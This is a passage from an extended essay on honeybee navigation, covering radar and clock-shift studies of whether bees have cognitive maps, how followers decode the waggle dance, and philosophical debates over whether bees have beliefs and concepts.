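James Gould published the first well-known evidence for a map in 1986. He caught bees as they left the hive for a feeder, released them at a different site, and reported that they flew towards the feeder along a line they had never flown before. *The cognitive map debate in insects* (Dhein, 2023) describes how several researchers challenged this. Rüdiger Wehner and Randolf Menzel did similar experiments and couldn't reproduce the result. Fred Dyer, Gould's former doctoral student, repeated the work and released bees in a quarry, where they couldn't see the landmarks they usually passed. They flew in the compass direction that would have taken them from the hive to the feeder. Gould's bees may therefore have been steering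 by landmarks they already knew from ordinary flights to the feeder.

Menzel began to change his mind around 2000. His group trained some bees to a fixed feeder and others to a feeder that circled the hive once every three hours. When the group released them somewhere else, the bees from the fixed feeder flew their usual course. The others had no usual course. The group expected them to need several displacements to get better at finding their way home, but they got home much faster than expected the first time. Menzel's group suggested that these bees had learned the area on the exploratory flights that young bees make before they start foraging, but didn't claim to have proved that bees have a map.

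Before radar tracking, experimenters could watch a displaced bee only until it flew out of sight, so they saw its mistaken first flight but not what followed. Menzel, Greggers and colleagues (2005) tracked whole flights with radar in *Honey bees navigate according to a map-like spatial memory*. The bees flew their old course, searched for a while, and then set off in a straight line. *Navigation and dance communication in honeybees* (Menzel, 2023) reports that about two thirds flew directly to the hive. The rest flew to the feeder first and then home along their usual route.

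The flights by way of the feeder are difficult to explain if a bee has learned only the way home from each landmark. They are weaker evidence that bees choose between two destinations, because only 10% of the bees that took this route landed at the feeder, and none searched there. Most of them were probably not going there for sugar and may have been using the feeder as a familiar point on the way home.

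Cruse and Wehner (2011), in *No Need for a Cognitive Map*, responded with an artificial neural network that combines path integration with a set of separate landmark memories. A second network, representing motivation, helps determine which memories are active. Menzel's group accepted that this model could reproduce the radar flights, but not that it was necessarily simpler for a bee's brain to implement than a map.

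A bee with separate memories could even fly to the feeder from a landmark. Suppose it recognises a tree and remembers that the tree is 300 m east of the hive, so the hive is 300 m to the west. It also remembers that the feeder is 400 m north of the hive. Adding "300 m west" and "400 m north" gives the route from the tree to the feeder, which is 500 m on a bearing of about 323°. The bee could do this without having flown that route before, and without a single memory containing the tree, the hive and the feeder.

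### Shifting the bees' clock

Bees use the sun to find compass directions, and because the sun moves, they need an internal clock to correct for the time of day. If the clock is slow, a bee trying to fly 300 m west will fly in the wrong direction. In *Way-finding in displaced clock-shifted bees proves bees use a cognitive map*, Cheeseman, Millar and colleagues (2014) used this error to test whether displaced bees get home by following vectors stored with landmarks.

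The experimenters caught bees leaving a feeder at nine in the morning. They kept some under general anaesthetic for six hours, which delays the bees' internal clock, and kept the others in a similar dark container. They then released both groups in a flat, open field and tracked them by radar.

| | Delayed clock | Normal clock |
|---|---|---|
| Average direction of the first flight | 24° | 322° |
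| Bees that reached the hive | 19 of 24 | 11 of 13 |
| Average time taken after the first flight | 154 seconds | 140 seconds |
| Average distance flown after the first flight | 1,687 m | 1,452 m |

The first flights of the two groups differed by 62°, in the direction expected from a slow clock. Yet the anaesthetised bees then got home about as well as the others. If they had followed more vectors based on the sun, they should have made the same kind of error again and become even more lost.

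The groups were small. Cheeseman and colleagues calculated that the numbers reaching the hive favoured "no effect" by about 3.5 to 1 over the hypothesis that the treatment might have had an effect of any size. The odds were almost even between "no effect" and the hypothesis that the treatment lowered the success rate by at most 20%. The experiment therefore can't rule out a small effect, but repeated errors of around 60° should have had a large effect.

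In a second experiment, the bees could see a line of bushes that they knew from their flights to the feeder. Both groups followed the bushes towards the hive almost from the start, and the clock made no clear difference even to their first flights.

According to Scientific American, Dyer thought the study was good evidence against vector addition based on the sun but wasn't yet convinced that bees have a map. Under the predictions above, a bee that steers by views would also get home with a slow clock.

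### Steering by familiar views

Dyer and twelve other researchers objected in a letter, *Still no convincing evidence for cognitive map use by honeybees* (Cheung, Collett and colleagues, 2014), that Cheeseman and colleagues had considered only one alternative to a map. They also found it odd to suppose that a bee could see enough of the terrain to tell where it was but not enough to steer by.

In *The internal maps of insects* (2019), Barbara Webb, who also signed the letter, explains how an insect could steer by views. On its early flights, the insect uses path integration to determine when it is facing home, and it stores what it sees at those moments. Later, it compares its current view with all the stored ones. The match is best when it faces the same way as when it stored the nearest view, so it moves in that direction and compares again. A blurred panorama is enough, and the comparison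 can be as simple as adding up the differences in brightness at each point. The insect doesn't need to know which stored view it is matching or where it stored it.

Webb and her colleagues have suggested that the mushroom body could store these views much as it stores odours. Each view would activate certain Kenyon cells, and learning would weaken their connections to an output neuron, so that the neuron responded less to familiar views than to unfamiliar ones. To follow a route, the insect would turn towards whichever view produced the weakest response. In simulations, a network like this could store enough views, potentially hundreds, to follow long routes through complex surroundings. But its output indicates only how familiar a view is, not what the insect will find if it keeps going.

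Cheung and colleagues made a computer model of the skyline at the experimental site from online maps and Cheeseman and colleagues' photographs. Even when the skyline was blurred, the view from two of the release points that best matched the feeder's view towards the hive was also roughly towards the hive. This suggests that views could guide a bee in that landscape, but it doesn't show that they did, especially since the bees in the first experiment turned for home elsewhere in the field.

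The letter also challenged the compass-shift explanation of the first flights. The anaesthetic might instead have erased the bees' home vector, in which case they may have been steering by views from the start. The direction expected from a slow clock was also the direction of the feeder they knew, and at least 8 of the 24 anaesthetised bees in the first experiment flew that way first.

Menzel replies that a bee's clock takes days to reset and that its eyes couldn't make out such a low skyline. The slow reset is no answer to the suggestion that the bees had lost their vector. The point about the skyline is better, but a flying bee can also see the ground, and Menzel himself thinks that bees learn what it looks like from above. In one of his experiments, bees that had learned to fly along a gravel road tended to follow other tracks parallel to it after they were moved. They were clearly using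 features on the ground, but a bee doesn't need a map to follow a track that looks like the right one.

Bees can even get home from places they are unlikely to have visited. Pahl, Zhu and colleagues (2011), in *Large Scale Homing in Honeybees*, released foragers up to 13 km from their hive. Bees released to the east, where they could use distant landmarks also visible from the hive, were more likely to return and returned faster.

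### Shortcuts without a map

An insect can take a new shortcut between two familiar places without a map, although researchers have often treated such shortcuts as the best evidence of one. If it knows its own distance and direction from the nest, and remembers a second feeder's distance and direction from the nest, it can work out the shortcut from these two vectors. In Webb's model, the insect recalls the second feeder's vector and steers to reduce the difference between that and its current position until it reaches the feeder.

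Voegeli and colleagues tested this by training desert ants to visit two feeders in separate channels at 45° to each other. The channel walls hid the landscape but left a strip of sky visible. The experimenters then removed the first feeder and opened a channel that ran past its position. One direction along this channel led to where the second feeder should have been, 4.1 m away. Of 60 ants, 40 first turned back on the side nearer the second feeder. Among ants that knew only the first feeder, eight first turned back on one side and nine on the other.

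The ants' mistakes are good evidence that they were using vectors. Seeing only a narrow strip of sky distorts an ant's compass readings, so the experimenters could estimate where each ant would wrongly place the second feeder. The ants' searches peaked closer to these mistaken positions than to the real one.

Bees also fly between feeding sites. Menzel describes an experiment with bees that knew one site from their own visits and another from a waggle dance. When the two sites were closer to each other than to the hive, bees flew from one to the other. When all three distances were equal, they flew between the sites at 300 m but returned to the hive at 650 m. This looks as if the bees were weighing the effort of the flight, but Webb points out that a rule against long shortcuts would produce the same behaviour.

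This method wouldn't help a displaced bee, because its running total would no longer give its true position. It would need to recognise where it was and recall the way home from there. In *Parallel vector memories in the brain of a bee*, Patel, Roberts and colleagues (2024) looked for such memories in bumblebees with clipped wings. The bees walked to a feeder in a round arena 1.5 m across, which had no useful landmarks. An overhead pattern of polarised light was their only compass.

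After three days of training, the experimenters turned the light pattern by 90°. A bee relying on its latest walk from the nest would still head home correctly, while one relying on its memory of the training would head 90° off course. Over ten trips, six bees gradually shifted from searching mainly in the old direction to searching in the new one.

In another experiment, researchers waited until each of 13 bees had headed correctly on two trips in a row, then carried it straight from the nest entrance to the feeder. Because it hadn't walked there, it had no running total to use. The bees still headed mostly in the new direction, but sometimes searched in the old one. They had apparently stored a second home vector in long-term memory without losing the first.

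Patel and colleagues suggest that bees could use such memories to make a "vector map". To set a direct course from one familiar place to another, a bee would recall the vector from the first place to the hive and combine it with the reverse of the vector from the second place to the hive. The team didn't test this, and both stored vectors belonged to the same feeder, so the experiment doesn't show that bees keep different vectors for different places. The bees also had to fall back on the light pattern, and the clock-shift results suggest that honeybees in a real landscape don't always do that.

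*A projectome of the bumblebee central complex* describes cells that might store these vectors. The cells could connect the mushroom body with the circuit for path integration, and there are 15 to 20 of them on each side of the brain. Nobody knows what they do, but if they store vectors, Patel and colleagues think the number of cells limits how many vectors a bumblebee can remember.

Whether any of this counts as a map depends partly on the definition. Patel and colleagues contrast their vector map with the central map that mammals are thought to have. Webb instead follows an earlier proposal that an animal has a map if it has linked path-integration coordinates to a set of places it recognises by sight. By that definition, a bee with a home vector for each of many landmarks would have a map. Webb's own model has no such links, and she thinks it explains most of the evidence, though not all.

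### Two students of the same teacher

Wehner and Menzel now lead the opposing sides, but both earned their doctorates under Martin Lindauer in 1967, and in 1990 they agreed that neither ants nor bees have a cognitive map. Dhein argues that they came to disagree because they worked on different animals and had different ideas about what makes a good explanation.

In his doctoral research, Wehner explained how bees recognise patterns by a template close to the eye. Menzel found that bees learn some colours faster than others, and because the eye couldn't account for this, he looked further inside the brain. In 1968 the two went to Israel to study bees, but the bees preferred a nearby orange orchard to their sugar water. Wehner noticed ants foraging alone and began to work on them instead. He went on to study desert ants extensively, which have few landmarks to learn, while Menzel kept studying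 learning in bees.

Dhein connects Wehner's approach with Konrad Lorenz, who explained much complex behaviour by instinct, and Menzel's with Edward Tolman, the psychologist who proposed in 1948 that rats have cognitive maps. This helps explain why each side finds it easy to discount the other's evidence. When a model reproduces a bee's flight without a map, Wehner's side sees a reason not to assume that bees have one. Menzel's side replies that the model's settings come from ants, which never see the land from above. That is a fair warning about applying results from ants to bees, but a better view of the ground would help a bee steer by views as well as make a map.

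The two views differ less than they seem to. The map Menzel proposed in 2023 consists of remembered pictures of the ground, each stored with information such as the way home, the sun's position and the bee's motivation at the time. The brain links neighbouring pictures because they overlap. Each picture on its own is much like a landmark with a vector attached. Menzel adds the links, which he thinks let a bee work out where it is and plan a route. Part of his evidence is that bees that follow a dance seem to expect particular features along the route.

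Dhein thinks the important disagreement is about how insects use their information. In Wehner's model, the insect's motivation helps determine which memories can affect its behaviour, so it knows where to go without knowing where it is. A bee with a map has the same information whatever its motivation.

Carruthers' argument is also about this, and some philosophers have relied on the biology to settle it. Michael Rescorla wrote that current science supports a clean division between information and motivation in honeybees. Dhein points out that Rescorla's evidence came from Menzel's side and included a diagram of the bee's mind that Menzel had adapted from Carruthers, so the diagram can't count as independent support for Carruthers' view.

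### What does a bee need in order to choose?

Carruthers says his argument that bees have beliefs and desires doesn't require them to have a map. Whether he is right depends on what they have instead.

If a bee has only familiar views, the argument that it has beliefs and desires faces a serious problem. Views that the bee stored while facing home can lead it home, but it can't use them to work out the way to a feeder. To get there, it needs views stored on flights to the feeder, and hunger would just switch it from one set to the other. Each need would then have its own learned routine, and Carruthers says a creature without a mind might have such routines.

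Carruthers would have a much stronger case that bees have beliefs if they could combine vectors. The memory that the hive is 300 m west of a tree could then help a bee fly home, to a feeder in the north or to a patch of clover in the south. With one vector for each of ten landmarks and one for each of five feeding sites, a bee could work out fifty different courses. The same memory would contribute to different actions, and how the parts fit together would matter, as Carruthers requires. A map would add information about how to get round obstacles or which places lie on the way to others, but a creature could have beliefs without knowing those things.

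However, like the imaginary bee's single memory slot, a vector indicates where a place is but not what is there. In Webb's model, the insect's memories are linked only to whether it is looking for food or going home, not to particular feeders.

Carruthers's argument works without a map if bees combine vectors, but not if they only match views. The clock-shift experiment complicates this because the bees don't seem to have followed sun-based vectors after their first mistake, which leaves a map or views. Their flights home strongly support his argument if they used a map, but hardly support it if they matched views.

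A similar experiment could test the choice directly. Bees would learn to find nectar at one site and pollen at another, and the experimenter would make the colony short of one of them. After delaying the bees' clocks, the experimenter would release them at a familiar landmark from which they had never flown to either site. If they set off for the food the colony needed, but with the error in direction expected from a delayed clock, they would be choosing a site by the food there and using vectors to reach it.

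## What the waggle dance says

A honeybee can get the direction and distance to a place it has never visited by following another bee's waggle dance. The dance might work like a command that simply sets off a flight. Or the follower might add the location to what it already knows about the area and use it as flexibly as a person uses directions from a stranger.

### Decoding a dance

The dancer runs in a straight line on the dark, vertical comb while waggling its abdomen, circles back and repeats the run. Straight up stands for the direction of the sun, so a run 30° to the right of vertical means the food is 30° to the right of the sun. The longer the run, the farther away the food is.

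In *Encoding and decoding of the information in the honeybee waggle dance*, Wang, Chen, Okada and colleagues (2025) filmed dances for a feeder 387 m from the hive on a bearing of 65° and found that each waggle stood for about 60 m. If the sun is on a bearing of 125° and a dancer runs 60° to the left of vertical while waggling six and a half times, the food is 60° to the left of the sun, on a bearing of 125° − 60° = 65°, and 6.5 × 60 m = 390 m away. If the sun has moved to 145° an hour later, a bee dancing for the same feeder has to run 80° to the left.

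The distance that one waggle represents changes with the distance to the feeder. It was about 70 m when the feeder was 773 m away and about 80 m when it was 2,300 m away, though these figures come from only four feeders.

Followers can't see the dance in the dark. Hadjitofi (2024), in *Neural mechanisms of dance communication in honeybees*, filmed them and found that the position of a follower's antennae varied with its angle to the dancer. A bee can also sense which way is down, so it could combine these cues to work out which way the dancer is pointing. Hadjitofi showed in a simulation that the central complex could do this with small changes to the circuit for path integration.

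### Where the errors come from

A follower can end up in the wrong place because the dancer misjudged its flight, because it danced inaccurately, or because the follower misread the dance.

Dancers misjudge distance when the scenery is unusual. In *Honeybee Odometry*, Tautz, Zhang and colleagues (2004) moved a feeder along a route that crossed 190 m of land, 240 m of water and 150 m of an island. On the first stretch of land, each metre lengthened the waggle run by 1.97 milliseconds. Over water, where there is less for a bee to see, each metre added only 0.55 milliseconds. The 240 m of water therefore added about as much waggling as 67 m of land.

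A follower that flies the same route sees the same scenery, so it misjudges the distance in the same way and can still reach the food. If its own route looks different, it searches in the wrong place. Scientific American reported an experiment in which bees flew to food through a tunnel and greatly overestimated the distance. Their recruits flew in the open and went too far.

The dances are also inaccurate. Hadjitofi, Messerich and colleagues (2025), in *Honeybees express foodward flight vectors after a detour*, found that nearly all the dancers filmed in Berlin were off by more than 60° on at least one or two waggle runs. Some of this scatter may be useful because it spreads recruits over a patch of flowers. Weidenmüller and Seeley (1999), in *Imprecision in waggle dances of the honeybee (Apis mellifera)*, tested this idea and found that dances for nearby food were less precise than dances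 for nest sites.

To find out what followers learn from such dances, the Berlin team measured which way they flew before landmarks could help them. Some foragers had learned to feed at the end of a 12.4 m tunnel whose patterned walls made it seem hundreds of metres long. The experimenters caught them and their new recruits leaving the hive and sent them through a different tunnel, 2 m long, that pointed up to 45° away from the food. The bees could see the sky through a mesh roof. A camera recorded which way they turned when they came out.

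On average, both the recruits and the foragers that had already been to the feeder turned towards where the food should have been. Individual bees varied a lot, and some recruits were more than 90° off. The foragers were scattered almost as widely as the recruits, although each one was fairly consistent from one test to the next. How accurately a forager flew had no apparent relationship to how precisely it danced.

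The team had filmed every waggle run that six of the recruits followed. The simulated circuit used the positions of these bees' antennae to predict their flights, and its predictions were better than those based on the dancer's actual angles. This suggests that part of the error arises in the follower, but six bees are too few to be sure.

The turns also bear on whether flying bees use path integration, which Egelhaaf and Lindemann doubted. After a 45° detour, a bee that only remembered a compass direction would turn back by 45°, whereas a bee that allowed for the 2 m it had just flown would turn back by 52°. The bees' turns varied too much for the experimenters to tell which they were doing. Some foragers that took several different detours seemed to aim for the same spot each time, as they would if they were keeping track of their position.

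Recruits do better by the end of their search than these first turns suggest. *Encoding and decoding of the information in the honeybee waggle dance* reports that recruits searched more precisely than expected from the scatter of the dances. They could have achieved this by averaging about eight waggle runs, though they may also have used their knowledge of the landscape.

### Where followers fly

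Karl von Frisch, who decoded the dance, concluded that recruits use it to find the food. For decades, researchers tested this mostly by counting the bees that arrived at feeders. *East Learns from West* reports one test in which Asian honeybees followed the dances of European honeybees for a feeder 500 m away. More of the Asian bees arrived at that feeder than at feeders 400 m or 600 m away. But a count of arrivals doesn't show how the bees got there, and smells or other bees can help a recruit on the last part of the flight.

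Riley, Greggers and colleagues (2005) provided better evidence in *The flight paths of honeybees recruited by the waggle dance*, using radar to track recruits. The bees flew roughly the direction and distance indicated by the dance, then began to search. When the experimenters carried recruits somewhere else, the bees flew the same direction and distance from there and ended up in the wrong place.

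This is what we would expect if the dance were only a flying instruction. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Honey bees infer source location from the dances of returning foragers*, looked at what displaced recruits did next. The dances indicated a feeder 384 m away on a bearing of 60°, at a place where the recruits had never found food. The experimenters released some recruits at the hive and others at five distant sites. The displaced bees first flew in roughly the danced direction, but many then searched towards the real feeder. At the three release sites east of the feeder, 45%, 69% and 94% of the recruits came closer to it than to the place where the danced vector would have taken them.

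Remembered views can't lead a bee to a feeder it has never visited. But a bee that recognised a tree and remembered the way from there to the hive could add the danced vector to that route and get a direct course from the tree to the food. A bee with a mental map could also work out this course. In either case, the bee would be combining what another bee had indicated with what it had learned itself.

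A simpler possibility is that the bees drifted towards home while searching. From the three eastern sites, the hive was also to the west, so this drift would have brought them closer to the feeder even if they weren't aiming for it. Wang and colleagues excluded the final straight flights home, but that doesn't rule out a gradual drift. Releasing recruits where the hive and the feeder lay in opposite directions would be a clearer test.

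### Expecting a road

If followers relate the dance to their memory of the landscape, they might expect to see particular things on the way. Wang, Mach and colleagues tested this in *Waggle-dance-recruited honeybees expect landscape structures* (2025). They trained dancers to a feeder north of the hive, along a gravel road, then released recruits at the hive, on a similar road elsewhere, or at the edge of a grass field only 185 m from that second road.

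| Release site | Recruits that flew the danced vector | Where they searched |
|---|---|---|
| Hive | 21 of 21 | Around the feeder, mostly just south of it |
| Similar road | 19 of 24 | Mainly along that road |
| Grass field | 12 of 21 | Mostly near the release site |

The difference in the number of vector flights between the road and the field could easily be due to chance, but the searches clearly differed. A dance contains no information about roads, so Wang, Mach and colleagues conclude that the followers remembered what lay in the danced direction and expected to see it.

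Two controls tested whether recruits simply tend to follow roads. In the first, recruits from a distant hive were released at the same spot on the second road and didn't follow it. In the other, the dancers had flown over grass to a different feeder, and recruits released on a north-running road searched around the release site instead of following the road.

However, the dances in both controls pointed roughly east-northeast, across the roads, while in the main experiment the dance and the road both pointed north. Recruits may follow any long feature that runs the way they are already trying to go, without having expected it. Ruling this out would require an experiment in which the dancers had flown north over grass. If their recruits then ignored a north-running road, there would be much stronger evidence that followers expect what the dancer saw.

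### Dances for food on a lake

A bee that knew what lay in the direction a dance indicated might also be able to tell when the dance was implausible. James Gould reported evidence of this in the 1980s. He trained foragers to visit a feeder in a boat on a lake. They danced for it, but hardly any recruits came. Gould suggested that the bees following the dance worked out the food's location, recognised that it was in the lake, and ignored the dance. If he was right, bees check the information in a dance against what they already know.

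Carruthers later cited support from the research group of Mandyam Srinivasan, who worked on the study of flights over land and water. Tautz and colleagues had noticed that a few recruits came to their feeder on land, but very few came once it was on the boat, although the marked foragers kept flying there and danced for it vigorously. Recruits reappeared at the island, and some were searching along its shore shortly before the boat arrived.

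Tautz and colleagues mention Gould's explanation as one of four. Recruits might also have misjudged the distance because they flew at a different height from the dancers, or they might have lacked the help that experienced foragers sometimes give near a feeder. The fourth possibility is that recruits found it harder to pinpoint a distance over water, but Tautz and colleagues think this unlikely because the boat was large and was the only object on the lake.

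The possibility that bees set out for the boat and missed it may deserve more weight than the researchers give it. By their figures, a follower that misread a waggle run by 100 milliseconds would be about 50 m off over land but about 180 m off over water, enough to put it on the shore or the island. More importantly, they counted recruits at the feeder, not followers that decided to stay in the hive, so they couldn't tell bees that disbelieved the dance from bees that believed it but never found the boat.

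In 2008, Margaret Wray, Thomas Seeley and two colleagues tested Gould's claim again, comparing dances for food on a lake with dances for food on land. They found that bees did not reject the lake dances. This result is stronger evidence than the earlier ones, because recruits can fail to reach a boat for many reasons, but they wouldn't respond to lake dances if they generally dismissed them.

There is no good evidence that a follower ever judges a dance to be false, but bees don't follow dances blindly. The foragers that Seeley observed waited for news of their old site and ignored dances for other places. According to *Navigation outside of the box*, a recruit that already has a feeder of its own may fly to that feeder or to the one the dance indicates, depending on the distance and angle between them. But a bee can prefer one site without doubting that there is food at the other. Displaced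 recruits also often cut short the flight indicated by the dance when the landscape looks wrong, which could be a check on the dance or just a reaction to being somewhere unexpected. *The Waggle Dance as an Intended Flight* leaves open whether young bees follow dances that point to areas they haven't explored.

### A description or an instruction?

A desert ant's home vector can serve as information and goal at once, and Millikan (1995) argues in *Pushmi-Pullyu Representations* that some signals between animals work the same way. When a hen calls her chicks to food, the call describes where the food is and directs the chicks to go there. The chicks don't need to form a belief about food first and then consult a desire to eat.

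Millikan thinks the waggle dance is probably another such signal. She considers these signals more primitive than separate beliefs and desires, because a creature can use a pure description only by combining it with a goal, which takes at least simple inference.

However, her own examples include a chairperson who ends a meeting by announcing that it is adjourned. The announcement both describes and directs, yet the people who hear it have beliefs and desires. The dance could likewise do both while the bees that follow it have separate beliefs and desires. Whether they do depends on the state that the dance produces in them.

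Michael Rescorla criticises Millikan for neglecting the bee's own navigational states. He separates a honeybee's information from its motivation. On his view, the dance adds to the bee's information, and the bee's motivation helps determine what it does next.

Millikan considers whether a dance makes the follower mark the nectar on an inner map. She replies that if the bee only ever uses the mark to fly there and collect nectar, the mark is itself both a description and an instruction. In *Teleosemantics and Pushmi-Pullyu Representations*, Artiga argues that theories like Millikan's, which explain what a representation means by its biological function, make every representation a mix of the two. If he is right, calling the dance a mixed signal doesn't place it below belief, because human beliefs would be mixed too.

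Even without that objection, Millikan's condition provides a useful test of whether a follower ever uses a danced location for anything except getting to the food. The displaced recruits don't settle this, because if they really aimed for the feeder, they could use the dance from many starting points, but always for the same purpose. The bees that fly from a danced site to a feeder they already know don't settle it either, because once at the danced site, they could work out where they are from their own running total. The foragers that wait in the hive come closer, since they remember a location overnight without flying to it, but they learned that location by going there themselves.

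## Do bees have concepts? Recombination and the learning of sameness

A bee that learned the location of food from a dance could use that location for other purposes only if it could separate it from the task of fetching food and combine it with other things it knows. Philosophers discuss this ability in terms of concepts, which are parts of thoughts that can recur in many other thoughts. Someone who has the concept of rain can believe that it will rain today, hope that it rains tomorrow and remember that it rained last week.

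Carruthers (2009), in *Invertebrate concepts confront the generality constraint (and win)*, starts from the idea that concepts are the building blocks of thought, so a creature that can't think has none. He considers the Australian digger wasp, which stops building the tower over her burrow when it is three of her body lengths high. Some state in the wasp must register that height. But if that state only ever ends one stage of one building routine, it isn't part of any thought, and there is little reason to call it a concept of three body lengths.

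### Two versions of the generality constraint

Gareth Evans proposed the generality constraint in *The Varieties of Reference* (1982). He held that to think "the kettle is hot" is to use two separate abilities, one for thinking about the kettle and one for thinking about things as hot. Anyone who can think both "the kettle is hot" and "the street is wet" must therefore be able to think "the kettle is wet" and "the street is hot". On the strong reading, every concept a thinker has must combine in this way with every other concept of a suitable kind. A thinker with concepts of 100 objects and 100 properties could then form 10,000 simple thoughts.

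Carruthers thinks this requirement is too strong. On his weak version, if a bee can think that nectar is north of the hive, it need only also be able to think that something else is north of the hive, and that nectar is somewhere else.

*Varieties of the generality constraint* warns that arguments go wrong when people appeal to the constraint without saying which interpretation they mean. Even Carruthers has worded the weak version in more than one way. In 2007 he required that some of the creature's other concepts could fill each role. His 2009 wording, quoted in *Do honeybees have concepts?* (Aguilera Dreyse, 2011), mentions concepts that the creature "could possess" and requires only that the new thoughts be "metaphysically possible" for it. This requirement is very hard to fail because the creature need not already have the other concepts. The 2007 wording is more useful because an experimenter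 could test it.

Bees fare well under the 2007 wording. According to Carruthers, they dance mostly for nectar but also for pollen, water, tree sap and possible nest sites. Any of these can apparently lie at any distance and direction within a bee's range. The strong version is harder to satisfy because it would also require a bee to represent the distance and direction between any two of these places.

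| What the bee would have to represent | Evidence that it can |
|---|---|
| Where nectar lies from the hive | Foragers fly there and dance for it |
| Where the hive lies from the nectar | Foragers fly home, though a running total of their movements could guide them |
| Where a nest cavity lies from the colony | Scouts dance for cavities |
| Where one feeding site lies from another | Some bees fly directly between two sites |
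| Where one nest cavity lies from another | Scouts travel between the colony and a cavity, so they may never need to know this |

Carruthers replies that there is a difference between never forming a thought and being unable to form it. Most people have never considered how far their dentist's office is from the nearest lighthouse, but they could. A scout may never think about where one cavity is in relation to another because it has no use for the information.

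This is a fair point, but it doesn't show that bees have the ability. The flights between feeding sites are some evidence that they do, because a bee that can work out a course from one feeder to another should be able to do the same for two cavities. An experimenter could check by letting a scout visit both cavities and then closing one while the scout was on its way there. If the scout flew straight from the closed cavity to the other, it would have combined two locations in a way it might never have needed before.

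Carruthers also suggests that people meet the strong constraint, when bees may not, because people can suppose things without believing or wanting them. A child pretends that a banana is a telephone, dials a number and talks as if Grandma had answered. Adults use the same ability to think through the consequences of an action or a theory. When supposing, people can combine any two concepts, however odd the result. Carruthers argues that this ability must have evolved in creatures that already had beliefs and made plans, since a creature without beliefs or plans would have no use for suppositions. If he is right, unlimited recombination can't be a requirement for having beliefs.

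Elisabeth Camp holds that recombination comes in degrees and need not be fully general. On her view, a creature's thought is more conceptual the more widely the creature can recombine its representations and the less its thinking depends on what is in front of it. A bee would then fall somewhere between the digger wasp and a person. This seems a better way to think about insects than a single threshold, because we then ask which parts of a bee's information combine with which others.

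### Does recombination require separate parts?

Jerry Fodor used a similar observation about human thought to argue that the brain must have a "language of thought". Anyone who can think that Mary loves John can also think that John loves Mary, a pattern Fodor called systematicity. He explained it by supposing that the brain's complex representations are made of simpler ones, much as a sentence is made of words. The main rival to this "classical" theory of cognition is "radical" connectionism, which holds that the brain's representations are patterns spread across many units, with no smaller representations inside them.

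Tetzlaff and Rey (2009), in *Systematicity and intentional realism in honeybee navigation*, apply this dispute to whether animals really have states such as beliefs or whether it is just convenient to talk as if they did. On the classical theory, an animal has representations that it can store, take apart and use at different times for different tasks. Standard connectionist designs don't provide such reusable parts, which makes it easier to regard an animal's beliefs as a useful fiction. Tetzlaff (2006), in *Bee-ing There*, had already argued that the systematicity of honeybee navigation supports the classical theory.

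Bees are systematic about direction and distance. A bee that can fly 200 m north and 500 m east can presumably also fly 500 m north and 200 m east, and a bee following a dance can act on a combination of direction and distance it has never encountered. But this doesn't require one part of the brain's representation to stand for the direction and another for the distance.

In Stone and colleagues' model of path integration, a ring of cells carries a wave of activity whose position gives the direction home and whose height gives the distance. Doubling the activity of every cell doubles the distance without changing the direction. In the simplified version with eight cells, moving the whole pattern one place round the ring changes the direction by 45° and keeps the distance the same. The ring can therefore represent any direction with any distance, within its limits, although no cell represents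 either one separately.

So the systematicity of bees' flights is good evidence that they represent direction and distance, but weaker evidence for a language of thought. The link between a location and what is there is a better place to look for separate parts. If a bee could store "nectar" or "pollen" with any location and swap them when the flowers changed, a label that attaches to different vectors would be a natural explanation, because the wave itself cannot encode one.

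Some theorists deny that anything in the brain represents anything else. They instead describe how an animal's brain, body and surroundings change together over time. Verdejo (2015), in *The systematicity challenge to anti-representational dynamicism*, uses honeybee communication to test this approach. He first describes systematicity purely as a pattern in behaviour, so that his argument doesn't assume that representations exist. He then argues that a theory of this kind either can't explain the pattern or ends up describing how a system of representations works.

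The first half of that dilemma is persuasive in the case of the dance. A follower has to keep a state that varies with the danced direction and distance from the time it leaves the dancer until it has flown the route, when the dance no longer affects its senses. That state guides the flight because of how it corresponds to a place, even if a theory describes it with equations and avoids the word "representation".

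### One idea of the hive or two?

Aguilera Dreyse accepts that bees compute with structured representations but denies that this gives them concepts. He argues against Carruthers' further claim that animal minds consist largely of modules, which are systems that each handle one kind of information and are mostly cut off from each other. For example, bees seem to navigate by the sun and by what they see when they are outside, but by gravity and smell inside the dark hive.

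Suppose that these are two modules and both represent the hive. The outdoor module might also represent blue, and the indoor one the smell of wax. The bee could then think "the hive is blue" only when outside, and "the hive smells of wax" only when inside. Aguilera Dreyse asks whether such a bee has one concept of the hive or two.

His answer depends on what makes two thoughts involve the same concept. Thoughts can be about the same thing and still involve different concepts. Someone can think about water as water, which may lead her to think of drinking, or as H₂O, which may lead her to think of chemistry. The two concepts refer to the same stuff, but they present it differently and play different roles in her reasoning. The bee's two representations of the hive would differ in both ways.

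Carruthers is willing to say that a bee has several languages of thought, one for each module. Aguilera Dreyse objects that nothing would then keep the bee's various ways of dealing with hives consistent, and that the bee might have only separate sorting abilities. Pigeons, for instance, can learn to sort photographs by whether they contain trees, but they may only be grouping visual features that trees have in common. He suggests that in people, language could provide a common medium that connects such abilities.

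The waggle dance is a problem for this argument, because dancers convert an angle to the sun into an angle to gravity and followers convert it back. Information about direction therefore crosses both ways between the two supposed modules. This shows that the two systems are not as separate as the example requires, though not that a bee has a single concept of the hive. Bumblebees can also recognise by touch an object they learned by sight, which is another sign that insects can share information between senses.

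Aguilera Dreyse's second objection is about recombination. He imagines a bee that can tell green, yellow and red flowers apart, but whose outdoor navigation module has no representation of red. It could think "the hive is green" and "the hive is yellow" but not "the hive is red". Such a bee violates the strong constraint but satisfies the weak one, so he thinks the weak constraint is too weak. A module could evolve with a handful of parts that combine in a few fixed ways, and the creature would have no way to use those parts outside their fixed roles.

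He is right that passing the weak constraint doesn't prove that a creature thinks. But the strong constraint has the same problem when a creature has few concepts. A drinks machine with buttons for "tea", "coffee", "large" and "small" can handle all four combinations of drink and size, so it recombines everything it has. Nobody would credit it with the concept of tea, because it can't use "tea" for anything except filling a cup. Recombination therefore needs to be considered alongside the other tests, such as whether the creature can use the same information for different goals and correct it in light of evidence.

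Other critics argue that a mind made entirely of modules could behave flexibly but could never recombine its concepts as freely as people do. This objection and those of Aguilera Dreyse apply only if bee minds are made of modules. Carruthers' best argument for bee beliefs suggests that they are not, because it depends on several kinds of behaviour using the same information about a place. Someone could accept that argument and reject his claims about modules. Aguilera Dreyse grants that a more integrated version of the theory might avoid his objections.

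### Learning a rule about sameness

Karl von Frisch, who decoded the bees' dance, thought that a brain the size of a grass seed was not made for thinking. *Cognitive neuroscience and miniature brains* (Giurfa, 2025) quotes this opinion and reviews the evidence against it.

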